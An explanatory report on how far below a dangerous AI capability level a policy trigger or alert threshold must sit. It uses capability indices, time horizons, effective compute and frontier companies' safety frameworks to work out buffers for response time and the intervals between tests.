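# Setting AI policy triggers early enough: capability growth, response time and false alarms

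## What a trigger is and why it can fire too late

A policy trigger is a threshold, fixed in advance, that sets off a stated response when a measured quantity reaches it. Flood authorities, health agencies and bank regulators all use them, and since 2023 AI companies have written them into their safety policies. If tests show that a model has some dangerous ability, the company must have certain protections in place. Triggers let people decide what to do while there is still time to argue about it. But protections take time to build, and the danger may keep growing in the meantime, so a trigger set exactly at the dangerous point fires too late, however good the measurement is.

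### A dyke and a rising sea

Picture a town behind a dyke that takes ten years to raise. The sea rises by one centimetre a year, and once it stands 50 centimetres above today's level a bad winter storm will send it over the top. That mark is the *hazard level*, the point at which serious harm becomes possible unless protections are in force. (In AI the hazard level is a capability, for instance being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon.)

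If the council starts building only when the sea reaches 50 centimetres, the town is exposed for ten years. Starting at 40 centimetres lets the builders finish just in time. The ten centimetres between the trigger and the hazard level are the *safety buffer*, and the ten years the sea takes to rise that far are the *lead time*.

The lead time has to cover the *response time*, which runs from when the sea reaches the trigger value to when the higher dyke is working, and so includes more than construction. If the harbour master reads the tide gauge every second year, two years may pass before anyone knows that the sea has reached the trigger value, and the council still has to find the money and hire a contractor. If construction takes ten years, the whole response can easily take thirteen, and then even the 40-centimetre trigger fires too late.

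The lead time must therefore be at least as long as the response time. Let t₀ be the time when the sea reaches the trigger value, t₁ the time when it reaches the hazard level, and t₂ the time when the protection starts working. The town is safe if t₂ ≤ t₁. Subtracting t₀ from both sides gives t₂ − t₀ ≤ t₁ − t₀, where the left side is the response time and the right side is the lead time.

The town can estimate how long the dyke will take to build from dykes it has built before, but how long the buffer lasts depends on how fast the sea rises after the trigger fires. If the rise speeds up to two centimetres a year just after that, the same ten centimetres last only five years, and the dyke is half built when the water arrives. A fixed buffer gives less time to respond as growth speeds up.

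A *miss* occurs when the hazard arrives before any trigger has fired or before the response is ready. A council that voted the money for a dyke when the sea passed the mark, but was still pouring concrete when the storm came, has missed. A *false alarm* occurs when a trigger fires but the hazard would not have arrived in the period the trigger was meant to cover, as when a town builds its dyke and the sea then stops rising for fifty years. False alarms are harder to identify for AI than for dykes, because an AI company can respond by pausing its own work. If nothing bad follows, the alarm may have been false, or the pause may have held the hazard off. Lowering the trigger makes misses rarer and usually makes false alarms more common.

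### Planning without a forecast

Triggers of this kind come from planning under *deep uncertainty*, where experts cannot agree on how likely the various futures are. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) argues that the traditional plan, designed for the most likely future, will probably fail if a different future occurs. Under its method, which the paper tries out on the Rhine delta in the Netherlands, planners commit to a few actions now and map the sequences of further actions, or pathways, that they could switch to later. A *signpost* is the information to track, such as sea level. A trigger is the critical value of a signpost at which a prepared action starts. An *adaptation tipping point* is the condition under which the present action no longer meets its objectives, so it corresponds to the hazard level.

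Planners don't need the exact date of a tipping point. Haasnoot and colleagues accept an estimate such as 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest. But such a range makes it hard to schedule a response by date. Suppose a response takes 15 years. A planner who counts back from the average date starts in year 35 and finishes in year 50, which is ten years late if the sea rises fast. Counting back from the earliest date means starting in year 25 and finishing in year 40, which is twenty years early if the sea rises slowly. Tying the start to the measured sea level rather than a date avoids much of this problem, because planners can gradually see from the measurements which future is happening.

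*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate change*, a later paper by Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen (2018), turned the reasoning into a procedure. Planners start at the tipping point and count back the time it takes to study, prepare and carry out the next action. This gives the "decision node", the last moment at which officials can decide and still avoid a gap in protection. The signal should come before that. (The paper uses "lead time" for the interval needed to prepare and act, but this report uses it as weather forecasters do, for the advance notice itself.) A signpost also has to be measurable, leave time to act, and convince the officials who will act on it. It should rarely raise a false alarm or miss a real change. Timeliness and reliability conflict, especially on coasts, where a trigger that planners can trust to fire before the threshold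 may well fire decades before it.

### If-then commitments

The counterpart in AI is the *if-then commitment*. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer commits that if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and that it will delay release or further development if necessary.

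Karnofsky's example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The "tripwire capability" is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that the person has a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Once a model has that ability, the developer may offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such help, and must store its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both shouldn't release the model or even keep it, which Karnofsky says probably means pausing development once there are signs that the tripwire is close.

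This scheme includes a buffer almost by accident, because the ideal test, having novices try to build a weapon, is out of the question. Evaluators instead set easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology, and a model that does badly on those is probably far from the tripwire. The commitment can take effect when such tests suggest that the dangerous ability is near, before there is proof that it is present. Karnofsky doesn't specify how near, in months or in units of capability.

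*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) connects these commitments with the older planning tradition. Governments mostly "predict then act", ranking risks by likelihood and impact and preparing for the worst. The British national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, which excludes much of what people fear from AI. An if-then commitment lets a government or company decide in advance who will act and how, without predicting when. Mengesha and colleagues say this only partly removes the need for prediction, and the dyke example shows why. If protections could be put in place overnight, a tripwire at the hazard level would need no forecast. But if they take a year, somebody has to judge how far capability will rise in that year before choosing where to set the tripwire.

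Most large developers have adopted policies of this kind. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares the published frameworks of twelve companies. Nine set capability thresholds, most often for help with biological weapons, for cyberattacks and for automating AI research. All twelve describe safeguards for models in use, and eleven describe security for model weights. Nine also address when or how often they test, which affects how long a model can be past a threshold before anyone notices.

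Unlike the town, which can't stop the sea, the companies can halt development or release. Eight of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting development if the dangerous capability emerges before the protections do, and nine set conditions for halting release. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, quoted in the Carnegie Endowment paper, covered the case where a model reaches a test threshold before protections are ready. The company would then either put further deployment or development on hold or add other measures, such as more precise early-warning tests. In principle, a halt makes any trigger early enough, because it extends the lead time for as long as the company waits, but it does so only for that company's models. Karnofsky suggests that early voluntary commitments could include an "escape clause" that lets a developer stop complying if a rival outside the scheme is close to building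 something more capable.

### Four measures of AI progress

A trigger for raising a dyke needs a tide gauge. AI has several rough equivalents of the gauge, which detect progress at different stages of a model's development.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores finished models on a single scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, builds it from results on many benchmarks, using a statistical method called item response theory. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the method places benchmarks on the same scale as models, so a model gets a score even if it has taken only some of the tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models arrived (models that work through a problem at length before answering).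 Models without reasoning training improved by about 6 points a year. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026, the highest score up to that time. Anthropic computes its own version, AECI, on a separate scale. A comment under the forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the company's estimate that its best models gained about 13.6 AECI points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6.

METR's *time horizon* uses a more intuitive unit, human working time. A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Growth can change speed, as it already has on both this measure and the ECI. Epoch AI estimates that the ECI's growth accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024 and the time horizon's by 40 percent in October 2024. In November 2026, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving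 rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

*Pretraining loss* is available earlier, before a model is finished. In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his company's pretraining losses back to GPT-3.5 and proposed limits based partly on them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Loss falls over time in both, but each company measures it on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes but not the values. Kaplan also points out that pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills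 such as writing code and solving science problems.

*Effective compute* comes earliest of all. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and a company knows roughly how many it will use before it starts. Effective compute adjusts this count for better algorithms, which get more out of each operation, so that equal values mean roughly equal capability. If a new method reaches the old result with half the operations, a training run that uses it counts double. The adjustment is large. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. The adjustment is also an estimate, unlike the raw count, which the company can look up.

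### Waiting for the flood

A *reactive* trigger fires on an incident or a demonstrated danger. After the North Sea flood of 1953, for example, the Dutch immediately began strengthening their dikes and building storm-surge barriers. The work took about half a century, according to ClimateChangePost. The trigger was clearly not a false alarm, but it was by definition a miss because the hazard came first. The country stayed partly exposed for decades afterwards.

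An *anticipatory* trigger fires on an indicator that changes before the hazard appears. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest two such indicators for AI: systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason for governments to revise plans that assume slow progress. They add that yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s.

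By this division, a test that fires only when a model already has the dangerous ability is a reactive trigger, even though it may look like foresight because nobody has been hurt yet. Harm becomes possible at the hazard level, so a response that isn't in place by then is late.

Reactive triggers remain in use because they persuade people. Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish signposts that follow the driving force, such as global sea level, from signposts that follow results, such as flood damage. The driving force tends to give an earlier and less noisy signal, but damage is more convincing to the authorities who have to pay. The Carnegie Endowment paper also concedes that noticing and reacting may be the best way to handle harms that build up through many small incidents. The argument for an anticipatory trigger is strongest where the first incident could be catastrophic and protection takes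 a long time to build.

An early signal does not have to set off the full response. The Dutch Delta Programme, which now prepares the country for climate change, has a Signal Group of ten experts who watch for developments that could upset its plans. When they warned that sea-level rise might accelerate, the programme commissioned more research rather than bringing forward its building works.

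## How far below the hazard level a trigger must sit

If the sea in the dyke example rises one centimetre a year and the whole response takes thirteen years, the council must set its trigger 13 centimetres below the hazard level to finish in time. The same calculation works for any indicator that grows steadily. For AI, the inputs are much less certain, and different reasonable guesses can move the trigger by more than two years' worth of progress.

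### The buffer under steady growth

Let H be the hazard level, T the trigger, g the indicator's growth per year and L the response time in years. The indicator stands at T when the trigger fires and at T + gL when the protection starts working. The protection is in time if T + gL ≤ H, so the highest safe trigger is

T = H − gL

and the safety buffer is gL. Halving the response time shrinks the buffer exactly as much as halving the growth rate would.

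The response time has three parts. *Noticing* lasts from when a model reaches the trigger value until the people in charge have a test result they believe. Its length depends on how often models are tested and how long the tests take. For a government that sees only released models, it also includes the time a developer keeps a new model in-house. Noticing may be getting slower, since the abilities that Kinniment and colleagues track are becoming harder to measure. *Deciding* lasts until someone with authority commits to the response. A trigger agreed in advance shortens this part, but people can still dispute the test result or the cost of the response. *Implementing* is everything after that, such as building safeguards, securing model weights, or writing rules and hiring inspectors.

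Suppose the hazard level is 190 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (an invented figure, since nobody has shown that any particular danger begins there), and that noticing takes 3 months, deciding 3 and implementing 12. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the best score would rise 3.5 points while people notice, 3.5 while they decide and 14 while they implement, so the trigger must sit 21 points below the hazard level, at 169. A planner who counted only the 12 months of implementing would put it at 176, and the protections would arrive six months late.

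Some real responses take far longer than 18 months. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that Congress can take several years to act and that a drug candidate typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through the American or European regulatory process. If "several" means three, a response that needs an act of Congress needs a buffer of 42 points, which puts the trigger at 148, roughly the level of OpenAI's o3-pro in June 2025. A new drug that takes seven and a half years needs a buffer of 105 points, which puts the trigger at 85, a score that small open models were getting in early 2023. Work on a response that slow has to start without waiting for a signal from the index.

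### A margin for being wrong

Shopkeepers face the same problem with stock that falls instead of an indicator that rises. A shop that sells ten kettles a week and waits three weeks for a delivery has to reorder while it still has 30. Because some weeks it sells fourteen and some deliveries come late, it should reorder earlier than that. Inventory theory has a standard formula for the stock level at which to reorder, called the *reorder point*, and the formula also applies to a rising indicator.

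Suppose growth in a single year averages g, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of s. If each year's growth is independent of the last, the variances add up, and growth over L years has a variance of L s². The response time varies too, with a standard deviation of d. Each extra year of response lets the indicator grow by another g, which contributes a variance of g² d². Adding the two and taking the square root gives the spread of growth during the response, so the trigger becomes

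T = H − gL − z √(L s² + g² d²)

where z sets how cautious the planner wants to be. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a z of 1.64 makes the protection early enough in 95 percent of cases, and 2.33 does so in 99 percent.

The example uses 3 points for s and half a year for d. The value of s is a rough guess based on Epoch AI's data, in which the best score rose by 11 to 18 points in twelve months, depending on the starting date. L s² is then 13.5 and g² d² is 49. The square root of their sum is 7.9, and multiplying by 1.64 gives a margin of 13 points, which lowers the trigger from 169 to 156.

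Nearly four-fifths of the variance in this example comes from uncertainty about how long the response will take. Halving that uncertainty would cut the margin from 13 points to about 8, while halving the uncertainty about growth would only cut it to 12. A government with these numbers would gain more from rehearsing its response than from improving its forecasts.

Scores also rise in steps, because they change only when a new model appears. If the best model stands at 153 and the next one scores 159, a trigger at 154 fires with five points of the buffer already gone. Planners can account for this by subtracting a further term, J, equal to the largest single jump they want to allow for. Six points is a reasonable value. In Epoch AI's data, o1-mini raised the record by 6.6 points in September 2024 and o1 by another 6.0 that December, while no later step through August 2026 exceeded 3.2.

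A planner can also base the buffer on a bad case instead of on statistics. If growth speeds up to 20 points a year and there is also one 6-point jump, the buffer is 30 + 6 = 36 points and the trigger is 154. Gemini 3 Pro was at 153 when Google released it in November 2025. Combining the bad case with the 95 percent margin lowers the trigger to about 136, which o1-mini reached in 2024.

| Assumptions (hazard level 190, 18-month response) | Buffer | Trigger | First model at or above the trigger |
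|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 21 | 169 | none by August 2026 |
| 14 points a year, 95% margin | 34 | 156 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 |
| 20 points a year, 6-point jump | 36 | 154 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 |
| 20 points a year, 6-point jump, 95% margin | 54 | 136 | o1-mini, September 2024 |

The scores in the table all come from the index as it stood on 1 September 2026, because mixing versions would spoil the comparison. On an older version from Epoch AI, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. On the September version they score 153.1 and 153.3, so GPT-5.2 has overtaken Gemini 3 Pro without either model changing. Epoch AI warns that this can happen, because it recalculates all scores together whenever new results come in. The index has since changed again. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new statistical method with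 better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Within days, a forum post, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026), pointed out a weakness in it. One point is about 26 days of growth at the recent pace, so a law or company policy with a trigger on this index would have to name the version, and someone would have to keep calculating it.

### Where the formula breaks down

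The values of z assume a normal distribution, in which very large surprises almost never happen. If growth instead follows a heavy-tailed distribution with the same standard deviation, such as Student's t with three degrees of freedom, the planner needs no larger margin at 95 percent. But cutting the chance of a miss to one in a thousand takes a z of 5.9 instead of 3.1. Upward surprises may also be larger than downward ones. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for the next record-setting model in December 2026 runs from less than 4 points below the trend line to more than 6 above it.

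Growth that speeds up during the response does more damage. Suppose the trigger fires at 169 and growth doubles to 28 points a year six months later. The score gains 7 points in the first six months and the remaining 14 in the next six, so it reaches 190 six months before the protections are ready. Individual companies have sped up by about that much. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist finds that the scores of OpenAI's best models began to climb about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025. If the growth rate instead rises gradually, by *a* points per year every year, the buffer becomes *gL* + ½*aL*². The extra term grows with the square of the response time, so acceleration adds most to the buffer when the response is slow.

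The formula also treats errors as independent. Over 18 months, independent monthly errors add up to about 4.2 times the error of a single month, because fast and slow months partly cancel. If a single cause, such as a new training method, makes all 18 months fast, the errors add up to 18 times that of a single month. Growth and response time may also be linked. When several powerful models arrive at once, the same few experts have to test them all, so the response slows down when it is most urgent. To account for these links, a planner can simulate many possible futures that include them, then choose the highest trigger that leaves enough time in 95 percent of those futures.

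The margin also needs a separate allowance for measurement error. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a toy model to estimate an AI system's ECI from a single hard mathematics test. A score of 50 percent gives the ECI to within 0.75 points, but a score of 95 percent leaves an uncertainty of 4 points, or more than three months of growth, because the test barely distinguishes between very strong systems. The post warns against trusting its exact curves, but any test that AI systems have nearly mastered will have this problem.

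### Indicators that double

METR's time horizon grows by doubling, so its buffer is a ratio. If the doubling time is D, an indicator that starts at T reaches T × 2^(L/D) by the end of the response. Setting this equal to H gives

T = H / 2^(L/D)

Suppose the hazard level is a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, and the time horizon doubles every 4 months. If a response takes 12 months, the time horizon doubles three times during the response, growing eightfold, so the trigger has to sit at 20 hours. This may look far too early even eight months into the response, when the time horizon is still 80 hours, but it then doubles to 160 in the last four months.

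Small changes in the inputs change this trigger substantially. It falls to 10 hours if the doubling time is 3 months, and to 7 hours if the doubling time stays at its original value but the response takes 18 months.

Taking logarithms turns the ratio back into the earlier subtraction, with growth counted in doublings. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also takes logarithms of the time horizon before looking for changes in its trend. Allowing for a sudden jump means also dividing the trigger by the size of the jump. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released ten weeks later. Allowing for one more jump of that size, a factor of about 2.5, lowers the 20-hour trigger to about 8 hours, which Opus 4.6 already exceeds at 12 hours.

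The two worked examples assume nearly the same speed of progress. When Epoch AI launched its index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double every 4.3 months.

### When the trigger is already behind

On the September data, the best score passed 154 in December 2025. It has probably passed 169 too, because Lee put GPT-6 Astra at 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, now top the index. With the invented hazard level and an 18-month response, the date for starting has already passed or soon will.

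Once a trigger has been passed, the response should start immediately, and the same arithmetic can be used to work out how late it will be. If the best model stands at 169, it is 21 points below the hazard level. At 14 points a year, it will take 18 months to get there, which is just enough time for the response. In the bad case, a jump uses up 6 points and growth of 20 points a year covers the other 15 in nine months, so the protections come nine months late. To avoid that delay, the response would have to take nine months instead of 18, or growth after the jump would have to fall to 10 points a year. Some mixture of the two would also do, as would a weaker stopgap that works within nine months.

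The pauses now under discussion are shorter than that. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier model by six weeks, to January. It also asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help improve future ones. Even if a 90-day wait stopped all growth at every company, it would close only a third of a nine-month gap.

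Raising the trigger to a level that no model has reached yet is justified only if new evidence shows that the hazard level is higher, growth slower or the response quicker than planners had thought. Otherwise, raising it hides the shortfall without reducing it. Planners will face strong pressure to raise it anyway, because a trigger 36 points below the hazard level fires while models still look harmless. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A legislator who reads that may doubt that action is urgent.

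A better reason for hesitating, according to Amodei, is that the exact form of the risks was unclear in 2023 and 2024, and laws written then could easily have imposed pointless requirements while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore backed transparency rules first and called for compulsory testing only later. Yet Amodei also fears that governments' current actions are at least a year behind AI's progress, and a year is 14 points on the recent trend. A staged response can address both worries. An early trigger can start work that doesn't depend on the details of the risks, such as hiring evaluators and drafting legal powers. If that shortens the main response by six months, the main trigger can be set at 176 instead of 169.

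### Does the scale mean anything?

Nobody knows the hazard level, which the calculations so far have taken as given. An error in it directly changes the lead time. If the danger actually begins at 180, a trigger at 169 gives a little over nine months instead of 18. The formula can account for some of this uncertainty by adding the variance of the hazard level under the square root. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95 percent margin grows from 13 points to 21, and the trigger falls from 156 to 148. Uncertainty about the hazard level then contributes more to the variance than all the other terms under the root combined.

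Lewis makes a more basic objection, that AI capability has no scale with equal intervals. Unlike a degree Celsius, a point on the ECI may not represent the same amount of change everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI converts benchmark results into capability with an S-shaped curve. The shape of the curve determines how far apart two models end up, and other curves fit the data about as well. Lewis argues that the results firmly support only the order of the models, much as an exam can show that one pupil is better at maths than another without showing that she is 50 percent better. Time horizons have the same problem. If capability rose in proportion to them, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a larger advance than all of AI's progress up to Opus 4.5.

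That is a strong argument against reading the size of a gap as an amount of intelligence, but it is a weaker objection to the buffer, which is about time. If the scale is stretched or squeezed without changing the order, each model still crosses the trigger and the hazard level on the same dates, so METR's time horizon and its logarithm give the same trigger. The planner needs the indicator to keep growing predictably in its own units, whatever those units mean.

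Lewis's doubts about that predictability are harder to answer. Benchmark designers keep writing new tests to separate the latest models, so the measure changes as the models do. He finds that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 separate models about one and a half times as sharply as older benchmarks. The sharper tests could have produced some of the apparent acceleration that year, though he calls the evidence far from conclusive. If the tests change in a similar way while the index rises from 169 to 190, it could climb faster or slower than 14 points a year with no change in the models' underlying progress, and the buffer would then be the wrong size.

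A general score is also an imprecise measure of any single danger. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, but Lee gives it 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower overall score but reached 167 on software engineering. A trigger meant to protect against cyberattacks could fire months early or late if it used the general score.

Lewis prefers to argue from concrete evidence, and for cyber risk he suggests incidents, insurance premiums, records of software flaws, tests of hacking ability and testimony from people in the field. The buffer formula works for any of these with a dated record of growth and an agreed danger level. Tests of hacking ability can give earlier warning than incidents and premiums, which would make reactive triggers.

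## How much capability is gained between safety checks

AI companies run full rounds of safety tests at intervals because each round needs specialists and a nearly finished model. A clean result describes the model on the day of the test, but it gives little information about what the company will train, or add to the model, before the next round.

### The alert threshold

Suppose a company tests every six months, and models become dangerous at 190 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (again an invented figure). In January its best model scores 188 and the testers find nothing dangerous. At 14 points a year, the company's best score passes 190 in under two months, but nobody finds out until July, when it is 195.

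To avoid this, the company needs an *alert threshold*, a lower test result that counts as a warning. If C is the check interval in years, g the growth per year and H the hazard level, the alert threshold A has to satisfy

A ≤ H − gC

With these numbers, A is 183. A company whose best model is just below 183 in January can't reach 190 before July unless growth speeds up.

The rule ensures that the warning comes before the danger, but the lead time can be as short as a few days. If a company scores 182.9 in January, just below the alert threshold of 183, it will score 189.9 in July and have only three days' warning. If it crosses 183 the day before a test, it has almost six months. The average over all possible crossing dates is three months. A company that needs a year to build its protections has to add a year's growth to the buffer, which lowers the alert threshold to 169.

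### Six times, four times, twice

Early company policies measured the interval between safety checks in effective compute. In its *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, Google aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The compute interval covers bigger or better-trained successors, while the fine-tuning interval covers models that improve without a new large training run. Google estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large.

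Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, had set the interval at 4x. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from that December, used 2x.

Google also promised early-warning tests that a model would pass before coming within 6x, or three months of fine-tuning, of a hazard level, which Google calls a "critical capability level". Passing is a warning sign because it means the model can do the task. This buffer equalled the interval between checks, so in the worst case it left no time to build safeguards. Google's answer was the hold on development or deployment described earlier. Anthropic's early policy combined a 6x buffer with a 4x interval, so a model that crossed the alert threshold just after one test would still be 1.5x short of the hazard level at the next.

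If effective compute grows 27x a year, a company that runs safety checks at every 6x increase and needs a year to build protections would need a buffer of 6 × 27, or 162x.

### From multiples to months

If effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, it takes 12 × ln(m) / ln(G) months to grow by a factor of m. The figure of 27x a year assumes that better algorithms contribute a factor of 6, and hardware and spending together a factor of 4.5. At that rate, effective compute grows 6x in about six and a half months.

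Both factors are uncertain. Kaplan's remark that algorithms have dominated recent progress suggests that raw compute may matter less than the factor of 4.5 implies. If raw compute stopped growing, effective compute would grow only 6x a year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses 9x a year as an illustration, with compute and algorithms each contributing a factor of 3. The table converts the three intervals into gains at each of these rates, assuming the best ECI score keeps rising by 14 points a year.

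| Growth in effective compute | 2x interval | 4x interval | 6x interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6x a year | 4.6 months, 5 points | 9.3 months, 11 points | 12 months, 14 points |
| 9x a year | 3.8 months, 4 points | 7.6 months, 9 points | 9.8 months, 11 points |
| 27x a year | 2.5 months, 3 points | 5 months, 6 points | 6.5 months, 7.5 points |

So a 6x interval could let through anything from 7.5 to 14 points of progress, depending on an estimate that outsiders can't easily check.

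One advantage of setting the interval in effective compute is that it shortens when progress speeds up, without a policy amendment. Anthropic's policy defines doubled progress as two years' worth of progress in one year, so growth of 9x a year becomes 81x. A 6x interval then shrinks from 9.8 months to 4.9. With a fixed six-month interval, twice as much capability would be gained between checks.

### How the numbers disappeared

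To use a 6x buffer, testers have to know what a model would score with one-sixth of the effective compute at which the danger begins. In principle, they can test a series of models with known effective compute and plot their scores. If scores on a hacking test rise by 10 percentage points with each doubling of effective compute, and the danger begins at 80 percent, the alert threshold belongs at 54 percent, because 6x is about 2.6 doublings. But if the ability arrives suddenly, a model may score 20 percent in one round of testing and 80 percent in the next.

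When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024, it reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the 6x buffer. It could not predict buffers with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It judged the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later.

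According to the same review, the latest tests finished three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic said that the delay had improved the tests, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. At 14 points a year, capability grows by about a tenth of a point in three days, whereas the extension adds 3.5 points to the growth between tests. The extension may still be worthwhile, since a rushed test can miss an ability that the model already has. But it is safe only if the alert threshold is also lowered by 3.5 points.

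The following February, version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) replaced the 6x and three-month aims with a promise to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any model that might show an exceptional jump in capability. It also introduced the term "alert threshold" for a test result indicating that a model may reach a critical level before the next tests. Google may test more often or adjust the alert threshold if the rate of progress suggests that the safety buffer is no longer adequate.

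That provision remains in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which was published in April and was still the newest edition in late September (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). It addresses the right problem, because when g rises in A = H − gC, a company can either shorten C or lower A. But the provision is optional, since it is worded with "may". Google gives no rate of progress at which it would have to act, and it describes the size of the buffer only by placing alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than critical levels. Google can also raise the alert threshold. If a model reaches it but Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level and that the risks are acceptable, the response may include updating the threshold.

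Google now ties its tests to events rather than a fixed interval. It assesses a new frontier model before the first external release, though it may exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version gets another full assessment if it is materially more capable and Google believes the gain could undermine its earlier case for accepting the risk. Google measures this gain against the last version that went through a full assessment, which can reveal a series of small improvements that together justify a new assessment even if none would alone.

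Testing by event could be stricter than testing at every 6x. Recent steps in the ECI record have been small, so a company that fully tested every record-setting model would usually see less growth between tests than the 7.5 points in the table. The weakness of testing by event is that the company decides what counts as a material gain.

Anthropic has also moved towards judgement. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, let the company deploy a model under existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The July 2026 version requires a Risk Report, a published assessment of the dangers of the company's models, every three to six months, in which time capabilities grow by 3.5 to 7 points. Because a report may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication, its information can be seven months old, or about 8 points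 behind, when the next report is published.

Extra analyses can fill some of the gap, because Anthropic has to publish one when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The policy also suggests it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds below the one for automated research, with less demanding protections, but it doesn't set any.

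### Gains after the test

A model can become more capable after testers finish testing it. Users can give it a web browser or a code interpreter, or put it inside *scaffolding*, software that breaks a job into steps and feeds the results back to the model. None of this requires another large training run.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues measured the gains from techniques applied after a model's initial training in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). For each technique, they estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement on a benchmark. For most techniques, it was more than 5 times as much, and for some, more than 20 times. The fine-tuning these techniques required typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

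A 5x gain uses up most of a 6x buffer, leaving a factor of 1.2, which lasts about three weeks if effective compute grows 27x a year. A 20x gain equals 11 months of growth at that rate and takes the model past the critical level. These figures come from particular benchmarks and older models, and gains from different techniques don't simply multiply, so the figures are more useful as a warning about the size of the problem than as a correction factor for current models.

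Reinforcement learning later produced large gains too, including the late-2024 jumps from o1-mini and o1. Those jumps total 12.6 points, well over the 7.5 points that a 6x buffer provides at growth of 27x a year. A measure of effective compute based only on how well models predict text would have missed much of this gain. A broader measure could include it, but only after someone had worked out how much the new training added.

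The usual remedy is to test the model with the help it is likely to get. Google tries to give models suitable scaffolding and extra computing time during tests, so that it assesses the systems people will probably build with them. This is hard to do well. Anthropic admitted in its 2024 review that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers, though it thought this was unlikely to have hidden much ability. Testers also can't try a technique that nobody has invented yet. The alert threshold therefore also has to be lowered to allow for later gains. If scaffolding might add 3 points before the next test, the threshold in the six-month example falls from 183 to 180.

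### Models at work before release

Tests timed to a release can come too late for dangers that arise inside the company. The delay matters less for biological weapons because the public can't use an unreleased model, though someone could still steal it. But a model that speeds up AI research does so as soon as the company's own researchers start using it. If they use it for three months before the tests, capability will have grown by 3.5 points before the company checks for the danger.

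Unreleased models already do a lot of this work. In August 2026, SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* reported that Anthropic was making heavy use of a model it called only Model 2, which was more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Researchers were using Model 2 to write software and automate engineering.

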